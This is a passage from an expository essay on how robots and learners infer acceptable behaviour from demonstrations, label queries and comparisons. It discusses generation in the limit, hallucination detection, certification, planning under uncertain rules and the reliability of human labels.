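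Playing safe can fail when the list is infinite. Take the earlier list on which the courier may make any number of stops, or any number except one. Any number that the teacher has not yet demonstrated might be the prohibited one, so no new behaviour satisfies all the remaining candidates. The learner can still succeed, by working down a numbered list: "no prohibition", "never 0 stops", "never 1 stop", "never 2 stops" and so on. After t demonstrations it does the following:

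1. Take the first t candidates and discard those that the demonstrations refute.
2. Among the rest, find each candidate that lies inside every remaining candidate before it.
3. Follow the last of these, and propose the smallest new number that it accepts.

In the table below, the teacher prohibits two stops.

| Stops demonstrated | Candidate added to the list | Candidate followed | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
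| 1 | no prohibition | no prohibition | 0, acceptable |
| 3 | never 0 | never 0 | 2, unacceptable |
| 0 | never 1 | no prohibition | 2, unacceptable |
| 5 | never 2 | never 2 | 4, acceptable |
| 4 | never 3 | never 2 | 6, acceptable |

From the fourth demonstration on, every proposal is acceptable. Other candidates, such as "never 7", may remain for a while, but the learner doesn't follow them because they allow two stops and so don't lie inside "never 2". If the teacher had no prohibition, the teacher would eventually demonstrate two stops, and the learner would start avoiding some other number. It would be wrong about the rule, but all its proposals would still be acceptable.

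The general proof works in the same way. The true specification has some position on the list. Each earlier candidate either contains it or rejects some behaviour that it accepts, and the teacher eventually demonstrates a behaviour that refutes each candidate that doesn't contain it. The true specification then lies inside every remaining candidate before it, so the learner finds it in step 2. Any candidate the learner finds further down the list must lie inside the true specification. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) also explains that the learner can therefore safely produce behaviours from these narrower candidates.

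This works for every countable list, including those on which Gold's theorem rules out identification. The containment argument still applies, since no demonstration can refute "no prohibition" when the teacher wants "never 2". But the learner can stop following a permissive candidate without refuting it.

The guarantee doesn't limit how long the learner will keep making mistakes. The courier proposed two stops twice before it settled, and it could have proposed them many more times if the demonstrations had come in a different order. This may be tolerable for a courier, but not for a robot whose mistakes break things.

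### A narrow range of behaviour

The learner can also become far too cautious. Suppose the first candidate accepts any number of stops. The other candidates are numbered from 1, and candidate n accepts every number up to n but only multiples of 2ⁿ above that. The teacher accepts any number and demonstrates 0, 1, 2 and so on. After seeing ten stops demonstrated, the learner follows candidate 10 and proposes 1,024 stops. After seeing 20, it proposes 1,048,576. Every proposal is acceptable, but the learner would never suggest 11 stops.

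Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe this as a tension between validity and breadth, and ask whether it is avoidable. As mentioned earlier, Kalavasis and colleagues prove that for most collections of languages it is not, at least for a large class of models that includes those predicting one token at a time. They train a model on random examples and define two goals:

- Consistency: as the number of examples grows, the probability that the model can output anything invalid, or anything from its training examples, approaches zero.
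- Breadth: the probability that the model can output every valid string it hasn't seen approaches one.

A model that only outputs "I am a language model" never outputs anything false, but it has almost no breadth. A model that had breadth and still never output anything false would eventually be able to produce all of the unseen part of the language and nothing else. That is close to identifying the language, so the earlier obstacle to identification applies here too. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) also studies this trade-off.

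On an ordinary day, a household robot may not need to know more than one acceptable way to do a task. Nobody minds if the table looks the same every evening. The robot needs to know other acceptable ways when something prevents it from doing what it usually does.

### Judging what a machine does

In Gold's setting, a learner can judge a single behaviour by calling it unacceptable until the teacher demonstrates it. If the behaviour is acceptable, the teacher will eventually demonstrate it and the learner will correct its judgement. But this doesn't help someone who needs an answer soon, and it fails if the teacher never demonstrates some of the behaviours they would accept.

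Judging everything that a machine might do is harder. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. Their detector receives correct statements one at a time and can check whether a language model would produce a given statement. It must eventually settle on the right answer about whether the model can produce anything incorrect.

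They prove that a detector that sees only correct statements can do this exactly when the list of languages is identifiable. One direction is straightforward, because a learner that has identified the specification can check the machine's possible behaviours against it one by one.

Conversely, suppose a reliable detector exists. A learner can treat each candidate specification as a machine that does everything the candidate accepts. Demonstrations eventually rule out every candidate that rejects some acceptable behaviour, and the detector eventually flags every candidate that accepts some unacceptable behaviour. The first candidate on the list that passes both tests must be the true specification, so the detector would make identification possible.

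(Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the impossibility with rules that accept only the multiples of some number, such as all even numbers. In fact, a detector can succeed on this list. The number 6 is a tell-tale for "multiples of 6", because any other rule on the list that accepts 6 also accepts all its multiples. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem, and the courier with at most one prohibited number is a valid example.)

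Examples labelled unacceptable remove the difficulty for every countable list. The detector reports no fault until the teacher labels something the machine can do as unacceptable, and it reports a fault from then on. If a courier robot can make any number of stops, the label "two stops is unacceptable" reveals the fault, but no number of acceptable trips could.

Karbasi and colleagues conclude that negative examples are necessary for detection. This is true for lists that aren't identifiable, but the detector in their proof is given a label for every possible behaviour without asking, as in Gold's result on labelled examples.

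### Being right and knowing it

A person deciding whether to leave a robot unsupervised needs to know whether it has stopped making mistakes. In October 2026, Mansouri, Pour and colleagues addressed this in *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation*. At each step, their learner proposes an infinite set of behaviours instead of a single behaviour. The learner is *stable* if this set eventually stops changing and contains only acceptable behaviours. It can *certify* the set if everything in it is acceptable under every specification consistent with the evidence.

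On some lists, such as the one for the courier with at most one prohibited number, a learner can generate but cannot become stable. If the teacher has no prohibition, the learner described above keeps changing which number it avoids. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas had already proved that no other learner can do better on such a list from demonstrations alone.

A learner that asks for one label at each step can become stable on every countable list. Like the learner that Bai and colleagues describe, it asks about behaviours in a fixed order and follows the first candidate that doesn't accept anything the teacher has rejected. The courier would follow "no prohibition" until the teacher rejected two stops, then switch to "never 2" for good.

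Labels can also make certification possible. Suppose the learner knows that the teacher prohibits exactly one number of stops. As explained earlier, it can identify that number from demonstrations, but it can never certify an infinite set of trips that way, because any number not yet demonstrated could be the prohibited one. If the teacher says that two stops is unacceptable, the learner can immediately certify every other number.

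But sometimes no finite number of labels is enough. Mansouri and colleagues prove this with a list of possible rules equivalent to this example. A courier goes by bicycle for every number of stops, except that there may be one number for which it must take a van. A learner can identify the rule from demonstrations alone by assuming that there is no exception until it sees a van. If there is no exception, the learner is right from the start, but even after a million questions, infinitely many exceptions remain possible, and it can certify only the trips that its evidence specifically covers.

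A learner can also certify some behaviour as acceptable when it can't identify the rule. Suppose the rule either lets the courier make any number of stops or forbids one particular odd number. Demonstrations don't make this rule identifiable, but every possible version allows even numbers, so the learner can certify those before it sees any demonstrations. Identifying the rule is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for certifying that behaviour is acceptable.

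Even when a learner can identify the whole specification, doing so may take far more examples than behaving acceptably. Suppose a courier's teacher either prohibits nothing or prohibits one number of stops from 0 to 1,022, which makes 1,024 possible rules. To show by demonstration that nothing is prohibited, the teacher must demonstrate all 1,023 of those numbers. A courier that always makes at least 1,023 stops needs no demonstrations to be sure that its behaviour is acceptable, although the extra stops might delay deliveries.

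### Planning for several specifications at once

Robots can use the same idea of following what the remaining candidates have in common. In their 2019 planning paper, Shah and colleagues start from a robot's beliefs about several formulas and ask what it should do while it is still unsure. A behaviour scores 1 for each formula it satisfies and −1 for each one it doesn't, and the robot can combine these scores in four ways:

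- *Most likely*: count only the formula with the highest probability.
- *Maximum coverage*: add up the scores of all the formulas equally.
- *Minimum regret*: weight each score by the formula's probability, then add them up.
- *Chance constrained*: do the same, but only for the most likely formulas, taking just enough of them to keep the total probability of the rest within a chosen limit.

With a belief of 0.3 in A and 0.7 in B, the scores at the dinner table are as follows.

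| Criterion | Plate, then bowl | Bowl only, or bowl then plate | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Maximum coverage | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Minimum regret | 1 | 0.4 | −1 |
| Chance constrained, 10% limit | 1 | 0.4 | −1 |
| Chance constrained, 30% limit | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.7 |

A robot that follows the most likely formula can choose among three behaviours, but two of them are wrong if the teacher wants A. A robot that minimises regret always chooses "plate, then bowl", which is acceptable in either case.

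Shah and colleagues consider minimum regret the natural choice for beliefs learned from demonstrations. Maximum coverage suits rules from several experts, because it satisfies as many of them as possible. The other two criteria save computation when a few formulas have most of the probability.

In Shah and colleagues' 2020 study with 27 participants, the robot minimised regret and never set the table incorrectly, even though it ranked a wrong formula first for 11 participants. For six of those 11, the formula differed from the true one by a single clause. This is good evidence that a robot can behave acceptably without identifying the specification.

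However, every execution began with all five objects within the robot's reach, so by repeating a demonstration the robot could always satisfy every formula that the demonstrations hadn't refuted. The study didn't test situations in which the robot can't satisfy all of those formulas.

### No plates left

Now suppose all the plates are in the dishwasher. The robot could leave the table empty, place the bowl, or place the fork with or without the bowl. None of these options satisfies A, and only placing the bowl alone satisfies B. The robot can't satisfy both formulas, so it has to weigh one against the other.

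Under minimum regret, placing only the bowl scores

P(B) − P(A) = 1 − 2 × P(A)

The right comparison is with the score for leaving the table empty, which is ambiguous in the 2019 paper. In the definition of minimum regret, a behaviour that satisfies neither formula scores −1. But in the planning problem that Shah and colleagues construct from this definition, the robot scores 0 until every formula has been conclusively satisfied or violated. An empty table violates neither formula yet, because the robot could still place something, so it scores 0.

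The choice matters if the teacher wants B but has always put the plate down first out of habit. The table uses the earlier beliefs from clause counting.

| Habitual dinners seen | Belief in A | Score for the bowl alone | If an empty table scores −1 | If an empty table scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.40 | places the bowl | places the bowl |
| 1 | 46% | 0.08 | places the bowl | places the bowl |
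| 2 | 63% | −0.26 | places the bowl | leaves the table empty |
| 5 | 93% | −0.86 | places the bowl | leaves the table empty |

If an empty table scores −1, the robot will place the bowl however low a probability it assigns to B, because doing so can't score worse than leaving the table empty. That suits a teacher who wants B, but a teacher who wants A would reject the table. If an empty table scores 0, the robot gives up after seeing only two dinners, even though the teacher who wants B would have accepted a bowl.

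Changing the scores can't solve this, because the right action depends on which rule the teacher has. A label for "bowl only" would settle which rule it is. If the label is "acceptable", the robot can place the bowl, and if it is "unacceptable", the robot should tell someone it needs a plate.

How much the answer matters depends on how often the plates run out. If there is always a clean plate, both answers lead to the same dinner. If there are none on one evening in 50, the answer matters about seven times a year. The robot could learn the same thing from a single dinner without plates, if it happened to see the teacher lay the table with only a bowl.

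### Which goals need a falsifying query?

A learner can behave acceptably in familiar circumstances without falsifying queries, either by repeating what it has seen or by choosing only behaviours that all the remaining candidate specifications allow. In theory it can even keep finding new acceptable behaviours, if people can tolerate an unknown number of mistakes first.

Queries are useful when the robot needs more than one way to do the task. A robot that is too strict can also learn from demonstrations, because the teacher may happen to show it an alternative. Asking lets the robot learn of an alternative before the plates run out.

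The case for asking about behaviour that might be unacceptable is strongest when someone has to rely on a judgement that a hypothesis, or a machine's behaviour, includes nothing unacceptable. The learner then needs labels for unacceptable behaviour, unless the candidate hypotheses meet Angluin's condition or it can assume something about how the teacher picks demonstrations. A person could volunteer these labels, but someone who has only seen the robot behave well has little reason to mention what it must not do.

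## Can people give the labels that these queries need?

Most of the arguments and experiments so far assume a teacher who labels every behaviour correctly, but real teachers hesitate, make mistakes and change their minds. A learner that chooses its questions well can make labelling harder, because the behaviours it would learn most from may be the ones the teacher is least sure about.

### 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second

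Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, imagine a robot learning how fast it should reach for a plate. The right speed could be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second, so a robot that tries to rule out half the possibilities asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would give it a full bit of information, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart. Label queries have the same problem. As the courier keeps halving the gap between acceptable and unacceptable numbers of stops, it ends up asking about the numbers nearest the limit. A teacher who only knows that "too many" is annoying will struggle to label those.

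Information gain already allows for this, provided the learner has a realistic model of the teacher:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the rule

Suppose a learner can ask one of two questions. The first would test a rule that the learner thinks is 50% likely, but the teacher mislabels behaviours of that kind 40% of the time, so the answer would give 0.03 bits of information. The second would test a rule that the learner thinks is 80% likely, and the teacher mislabels those behaviours 1% of the time. Its answer would give 0.65 bits, over 20 times as much, but uncertainty sampling would choose the first question.

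Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with an older, popular method that chooses the question expected to eliminate the most possibilities. They prove that a pair of identical behaviours maximises the older method's formula, even though the answer would be worthless. In four simulated tasks, users gave 5.1 to 6.0 wrong answers on average with the older method and 2.8 to 3.5 with information gain. An "about equal" option reduced this further, to between 1.1 and 1.7. In studies with 15 people watching simulations and 12 watching a real robot, participants also found the information-gain questions easier. All these questions were comparisons, so the results apply to labels only by analogy.

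The problem is more serious for some rules than for others. Speed varies continuously, so some behaviours always lie close to the limit. "Bowl only" separates A from B without being a borderline case, because the plate is either there or not. If a person can't tell 4.9 from 5.1, choosing the wrong one usually does little harm, but a similar mistake about how close a car may drive to a cliff can do more.

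### One wrong label

If the teacher wants B but hurriedly labels "bowl only" unacceptable, a strict version space permanently eliminates the true rule. If one label in ten is wrong at random, the chance that ten labels are all correct is 35%.

The learner could ask each question three times and go with the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the answers are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

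The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, and the chance of getting all ten questions right rises to 75%. The learner needs the third answer only when the first two differ, so it asks each question 2.2 times on average.

The learner can lower the probability of a hypothesis instead of deleting it. If it expects one answer in ten to be wrong, each answer multiplies the odds of the hypothesis that predicted it by nine. If its belief in B starts at 70%, the mistaken label reduces it to 21%. A correct answer to another question that separates A from B brings it back to 70%, and a second raises it to 95%.

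In *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019) use this kind of update for factory vehicles. The user marks one-way roads, speed limits and areas to avoid on a map, then compares routes that break some of these rules to save time. Their earlier learner rejected any route that conflicted with an answer. The new one keeps a probability for each route that might be best, and the researchers prove that it converges on the route the user wants if every answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

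Both remedies assume that mistakes are independent. But if the teacher misunderstood what the robot did, asking again will probably produce the same wrong answer. Suppose half of the 10% error rate comes from behaviours that the teacher always mislabels. A majority of three then reduces the error rate only to 5.8%, and further repetition cannot bring it below 5%. The learner that uses probabilities also becomes confident in its mistake. Three wrong answers about "bowl only" would reduce its belief in B to 0.3%, for the same reason that five habitual dinners misled it earlier.

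There is some evidence that people's errors persist. Phelps, Naeger and colleagues (2015), in *Pairwise comparison versus Likert scale for biomedical image assessment*, asked people to rate the sharpness of ten versions of a chest X-ray on a ten-point scale. When people repeated their ratings, agreement with the true sharpness rose only from 0.83 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect. Hoeijmakers, Martens and colleagues (2024), in *How subjective CT image quality assessment becomes surprisingly reliable*, found that some of their six observers consistently gave lower scores than others.

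Varying the question is therefore safer than repeating it. "Bowl, then plate" also separates A from B, and a teacher who misread the first execution may understand the second. Asking several people makes the mistakes more independent, but those people may want different things.

### Do people compare better than they label?

Shah and colleagues (2023) say people are "relatively bad at answering membership queries" and recommend comparisons instead. They cite three studies in support, including the one by Phelps and colleagues. None of the three measured how accurately people label single behaviours as acceptable or unacceptable.

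Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, tested comparisons against demonstrations. Fifteen people trained a robot arm to reach a goal without hitting a block, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The participants thought the robot did better with the comparisons, and many said the arm was hard to steer. Palan and colleagues describe comparisons as more accurate but less informative than demonstrations. Shah and colleagues attribute almost the same sentence to them, but with label queries in place of demonstrations.

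The other two studies used rating scales. In the X-ray study, comparisons agreed perfectly with the true sharpness, while agreement for ratings was 0.83. When the researchers used ranked ratings, agreement was 0.99, which suggests that people knew the order of the images but not where each belonged on the scale. In *Beyond Likert ratings*, Burton, Burton and colleagues (2021) asked children and adults how trustworthy faces looked. People who picked the most and least trustworthy of five faces were more consistent from one session to the next than people who rated each face from 1 to 5. But when Burton and colleagues averaged over all the adults, ratings were slightly more reliable.

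Shah, Parekh and colleagues measured accuracy more directly in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014). They gave each task to 100 people online, who either compared pairs of items or estimated a number for each item. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger. The table shows the five tasks with known answers.

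| Task | Errors when people compared | Errors when people gave numbers |
|---|---|---|
| How much of a box a circle fills | 6% | 18% |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% |
| Number of misspelt words in a text | 40% | 46% |

Comparing was more accurate in every task, though for misspelt words it was barely better than chance. In the study by Hoeijmakers and colleagues, comparisons doubled the agreement between observers on scans of similar quality, from 0.28 to 0.56. But ranking 50 scans took about 220 comparisons, while rating them took 50 answers.

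The closest evidence about yes-or-no labels comes from a pilot study of eye disease, *Grading Diabetic Retinopathy Using Comparative Assessment*. Graders who judged images directly tended to see disease in healthy eyes. Comparing images in pairs led to better recognition of healthy eyes and more consistent results.

So there is good evidence that people compare more reliably than they rate on a numerical scale, but it is less clear that they compare more reliably than they label. Someone unsure whether a table setting deserves 6 or 7 out of 10 may still be certain that it is acceptable. Shah, Parekh and colleagues suggest first trying both kinds of question on a few items with known answers. A robot's designer could do something similar by replaying a teacher's own demonstrations and asking the teacher to label them, although this would reveal only how often the teacher wrongly rejects acceptable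 behaviour.

### Preferences that respect acceptability

To connect the two kinds of question, Shah and colleagues (2023) assume that the teacher never ranks an unacceptable behaviour above an acceptable one or level with it. Write x ⪯ y if the teacher considers y at least as good as x, and let φ(x) be 1 if x is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. The preferences respect acceptability if

x ⪯ y implies φ(x) ≤ φ(y)

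So if x is acceptable, anything at least as good as x is acceptable too. The teacher may also say that two behaviours can't be compared, which gives the learner no information.

A comparison can sometimes replace a label. Suppose the learner is deciding between two rules, "the bowl is compulsory" and "the plate is compulsory", and asks the teacher to compare "bowl only" with "plate only". If the teacher prefers "bowl only", the second rule must be wrong, because under that rule the teacher would have preferred an unacceptable table to an acceptable one. If the teacher ranks them equally, both rules are wrong.

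The learner repeats these steps until one candidate remains:

1. Find the most useful label query and the most useful comparison, using a small sample of candidates and behaviours.
2. For each question, multiply its cost by the fraction of candidates likely to survive the answer. One estimate assumes the least helpful informative answer, and another uses the average result of similar questions so far.
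3. Choose a question at random, favouring those with low estimates and relying more on whichever kind of estimate has worked better.
4. Ask the question and remove every candidate that conflicts with the answer.

Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated teachers on a common benchmark of seven small automata. One of them accepts any string with no more than two 0s in a row. The next table gives averages over 20 runs in which one label counted as much as eight comparisons. The last two columns show eight times the number of labels plus the number of comparisons.

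| Automaton | Labels, without comparisons | Labels, with comparisons | Comparisons | Total cost without | Total cost with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 29 | 28 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 56 | 36 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 58 | 38 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 133 | 139 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 91 | 43 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 54 | 47 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 150 | 176 |

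(Both versions also used equivalence queries, in equal numbers.)

The learner needed fewer labels for every automaton, and less than half as many for the fifth, but the total number of questions always rose. For the fourth and seventh automata, the comparisons outweighed the labels they saved, even at this exchange rate. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they could select questions better. They also designed the simulated preferences to be informative, and a real person's may be less so.

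Asking both kinds of question can expose mistakes. If a teacher prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, at least one answer must be wrong. The same is true if the teacher prefers a behaviour they have called unacceptable to one they have called acceptable. The learner can then ask the teacher to correct an answer, or drop the conflicting answers and continue. In a test with random errors, the learner needed more questions as the error rate rose.

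Answers can conflict even when nobody has made a mistake. A parent might ban forks because of a toddler but still think the table looks nicer with them, so the learner has to specify which kind of "better" it is asking about. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) also found that direct comparisons differ from those implied by numerical scores, with stronger evidence of a difference in more subjective tasks.

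### Eight dinners and nine cut-offs

Even reliable comparisons can't fully replace labels. Suppose a teacher has ranked eight table settings from best to worst. The acceptable ones must come first, but there could be any number from none to eight, so nine cut-offs fit the ranking. More comparisons among the eight would not help, because the learner already knows the whole order.

Labels settle the matter quickly. Three labels have only eight possible sequences of answers, too few for nine cut-offs, but four are always enough:

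| Setting in the question | Teacher's answer | Possible numbers of acceptable settings |
|---|---|---|
| 4th best | acceptable | 4 to 8 |
| 6th best | acceptable | 6 to 8 |
| 7th best | acceptable | 7 or 8 |
| 8th best | unacceptable | 7 |

Without the ranking, the learner might have needed all eight labels instead of four. But ranking eight settings can take 16 comparisons, which is four for each label saved.

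Comparisons can fail to separate A from B for the same reason, as with the teacher described earlier who wants B but likes the look of a plate. A comparison sometimes refutes B, for instance if a teacher who wants A happens to prefer "plate only" to "bowl only", but the learner can't count on that preference.

People may also disagree most about the cut-off. According to *SmartPlus*, a paper on an eye disease of premature babies, experts disagree about a key diagnosis mainly because they use different cut-offs for the same gradual changes in blood vessels. Comparisons would not resolve that disagreement.

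### When the question itself does harm

To discover that a hypothesis is too permissive, the learner has to ask about something unacceptable. A table without a plate is harmless, but a robot should not put a saucer on top of a cup to find out whether its owner minds.

The learner can show the behaviour without performing it. In Wilde and colleagues' system, the user sees alternative routes on a screen while the vehicle can keep using the user's current preferred route. ReQueST, described earlier, similarly uses simulated behaviour. For a simple rule, the learner may only need to ask, "Would it be all right if I put out only the bowl?"

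The teacher then judges the picture or the sentence, which may leave out what matters. A line on a map doesn't show how close the vehicle comes to a pedestrian. Some tasks have no good simulation, so the robot has to choose the least harmful behaviour that would still separate the hypotheses. To find out whether 5 metres per second is the limit, it could try 5.5 instead of 10. But people find such borderline questions hard to answer, so the safer test may produce a less reliable label.

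### Defects that the teacher doesn't see

A label depends on what the teacher noticed. One participant in Palan and colleagues' study had trouble telling what they were being asked to compare, and wanted the robot to communicate which path avoided a collision better. In the spelling task, people got 40% of the comparisons wrong even though they could see the whole text.

If two behaviours look the same to the teacher, they will get the same label, so no label query can separate hypotheses that disagree only about a difference the teacher can't see. Suppose the robot sometimes takes a bowl from the dishwasher before the wash has finished, and the bowl looks clean. The teacher calls the table acceptable, so the learner can't rule out a rule that allows unwashed bowls. Missed defects always bias the learner towards a rule that is too permissive. A majority vote doesn't help if every voter misses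 the same defect.

The robot can help by reporting what the teacher can't see, such as where the bowl came from. Bıyık and colleagues tested a way to make questions easier to interpret by favouring pairs of behaviours that differ mainly in one respect. Both approaches require the designer to know which facts might matter. Someone who understands hygiene would think of the dishwasher, but a learner that represents behaviour only as an ordered list of objects cannot mention it.

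### Teachers without a fixed rule

A person may never have considered whether a table needs a plate, and may decide only when the robot asks. Their answer might depend on whether there is soup that evening, or on what they were shown a moment earlier. In Hoeijmakers and colleagues' study, the observers rated 25 of the scans again at least two weeks later. Their agreement with their own earlier ratings ranged from 0.01 to 0.61, where 1 is perfect. Comparisons improved this agreement for four of the six observers but made it worse for one.

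Some answers seem inconsistent because they follow a rule that the learner can't express. Wilde and colleagues give the example of a warehouse operator who prefers different routes on different weekdays. If the learner doesn't record the day, this operator will seem erratic. Adding the day, or the menu, to the description of each behaviour could make the answers consistent, but the learner would have to consider more hypotheses and ask more questions. If the standard itself is changing, the learner could give recent answers more weight. It could also accept "I'm not sure" as an answer, and avoid the behaviour the person is unsure about when there is a clearly acceptable alternative.

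Tolerance for mistakes makes a missing rule harder to detect. In a strict version space, enough conflicting answers eliminate every candidate rule, which shows that either a label or the list of candidates is wrong. A learner that uses probabilities always has some rule it ranks as most likely, and can attribute any conflict to a slip by the teacher. A learner that drops conflicting answers may likewise discard correct ones as slips. When a conflict appears, the learner should first ask about the same behaviour again in the same circumstances. If the answer changes, the conflict probably came from a slip. If it doesn't, the learner should ask the teacher for a reason, since the teacher's rule may not be on the list.
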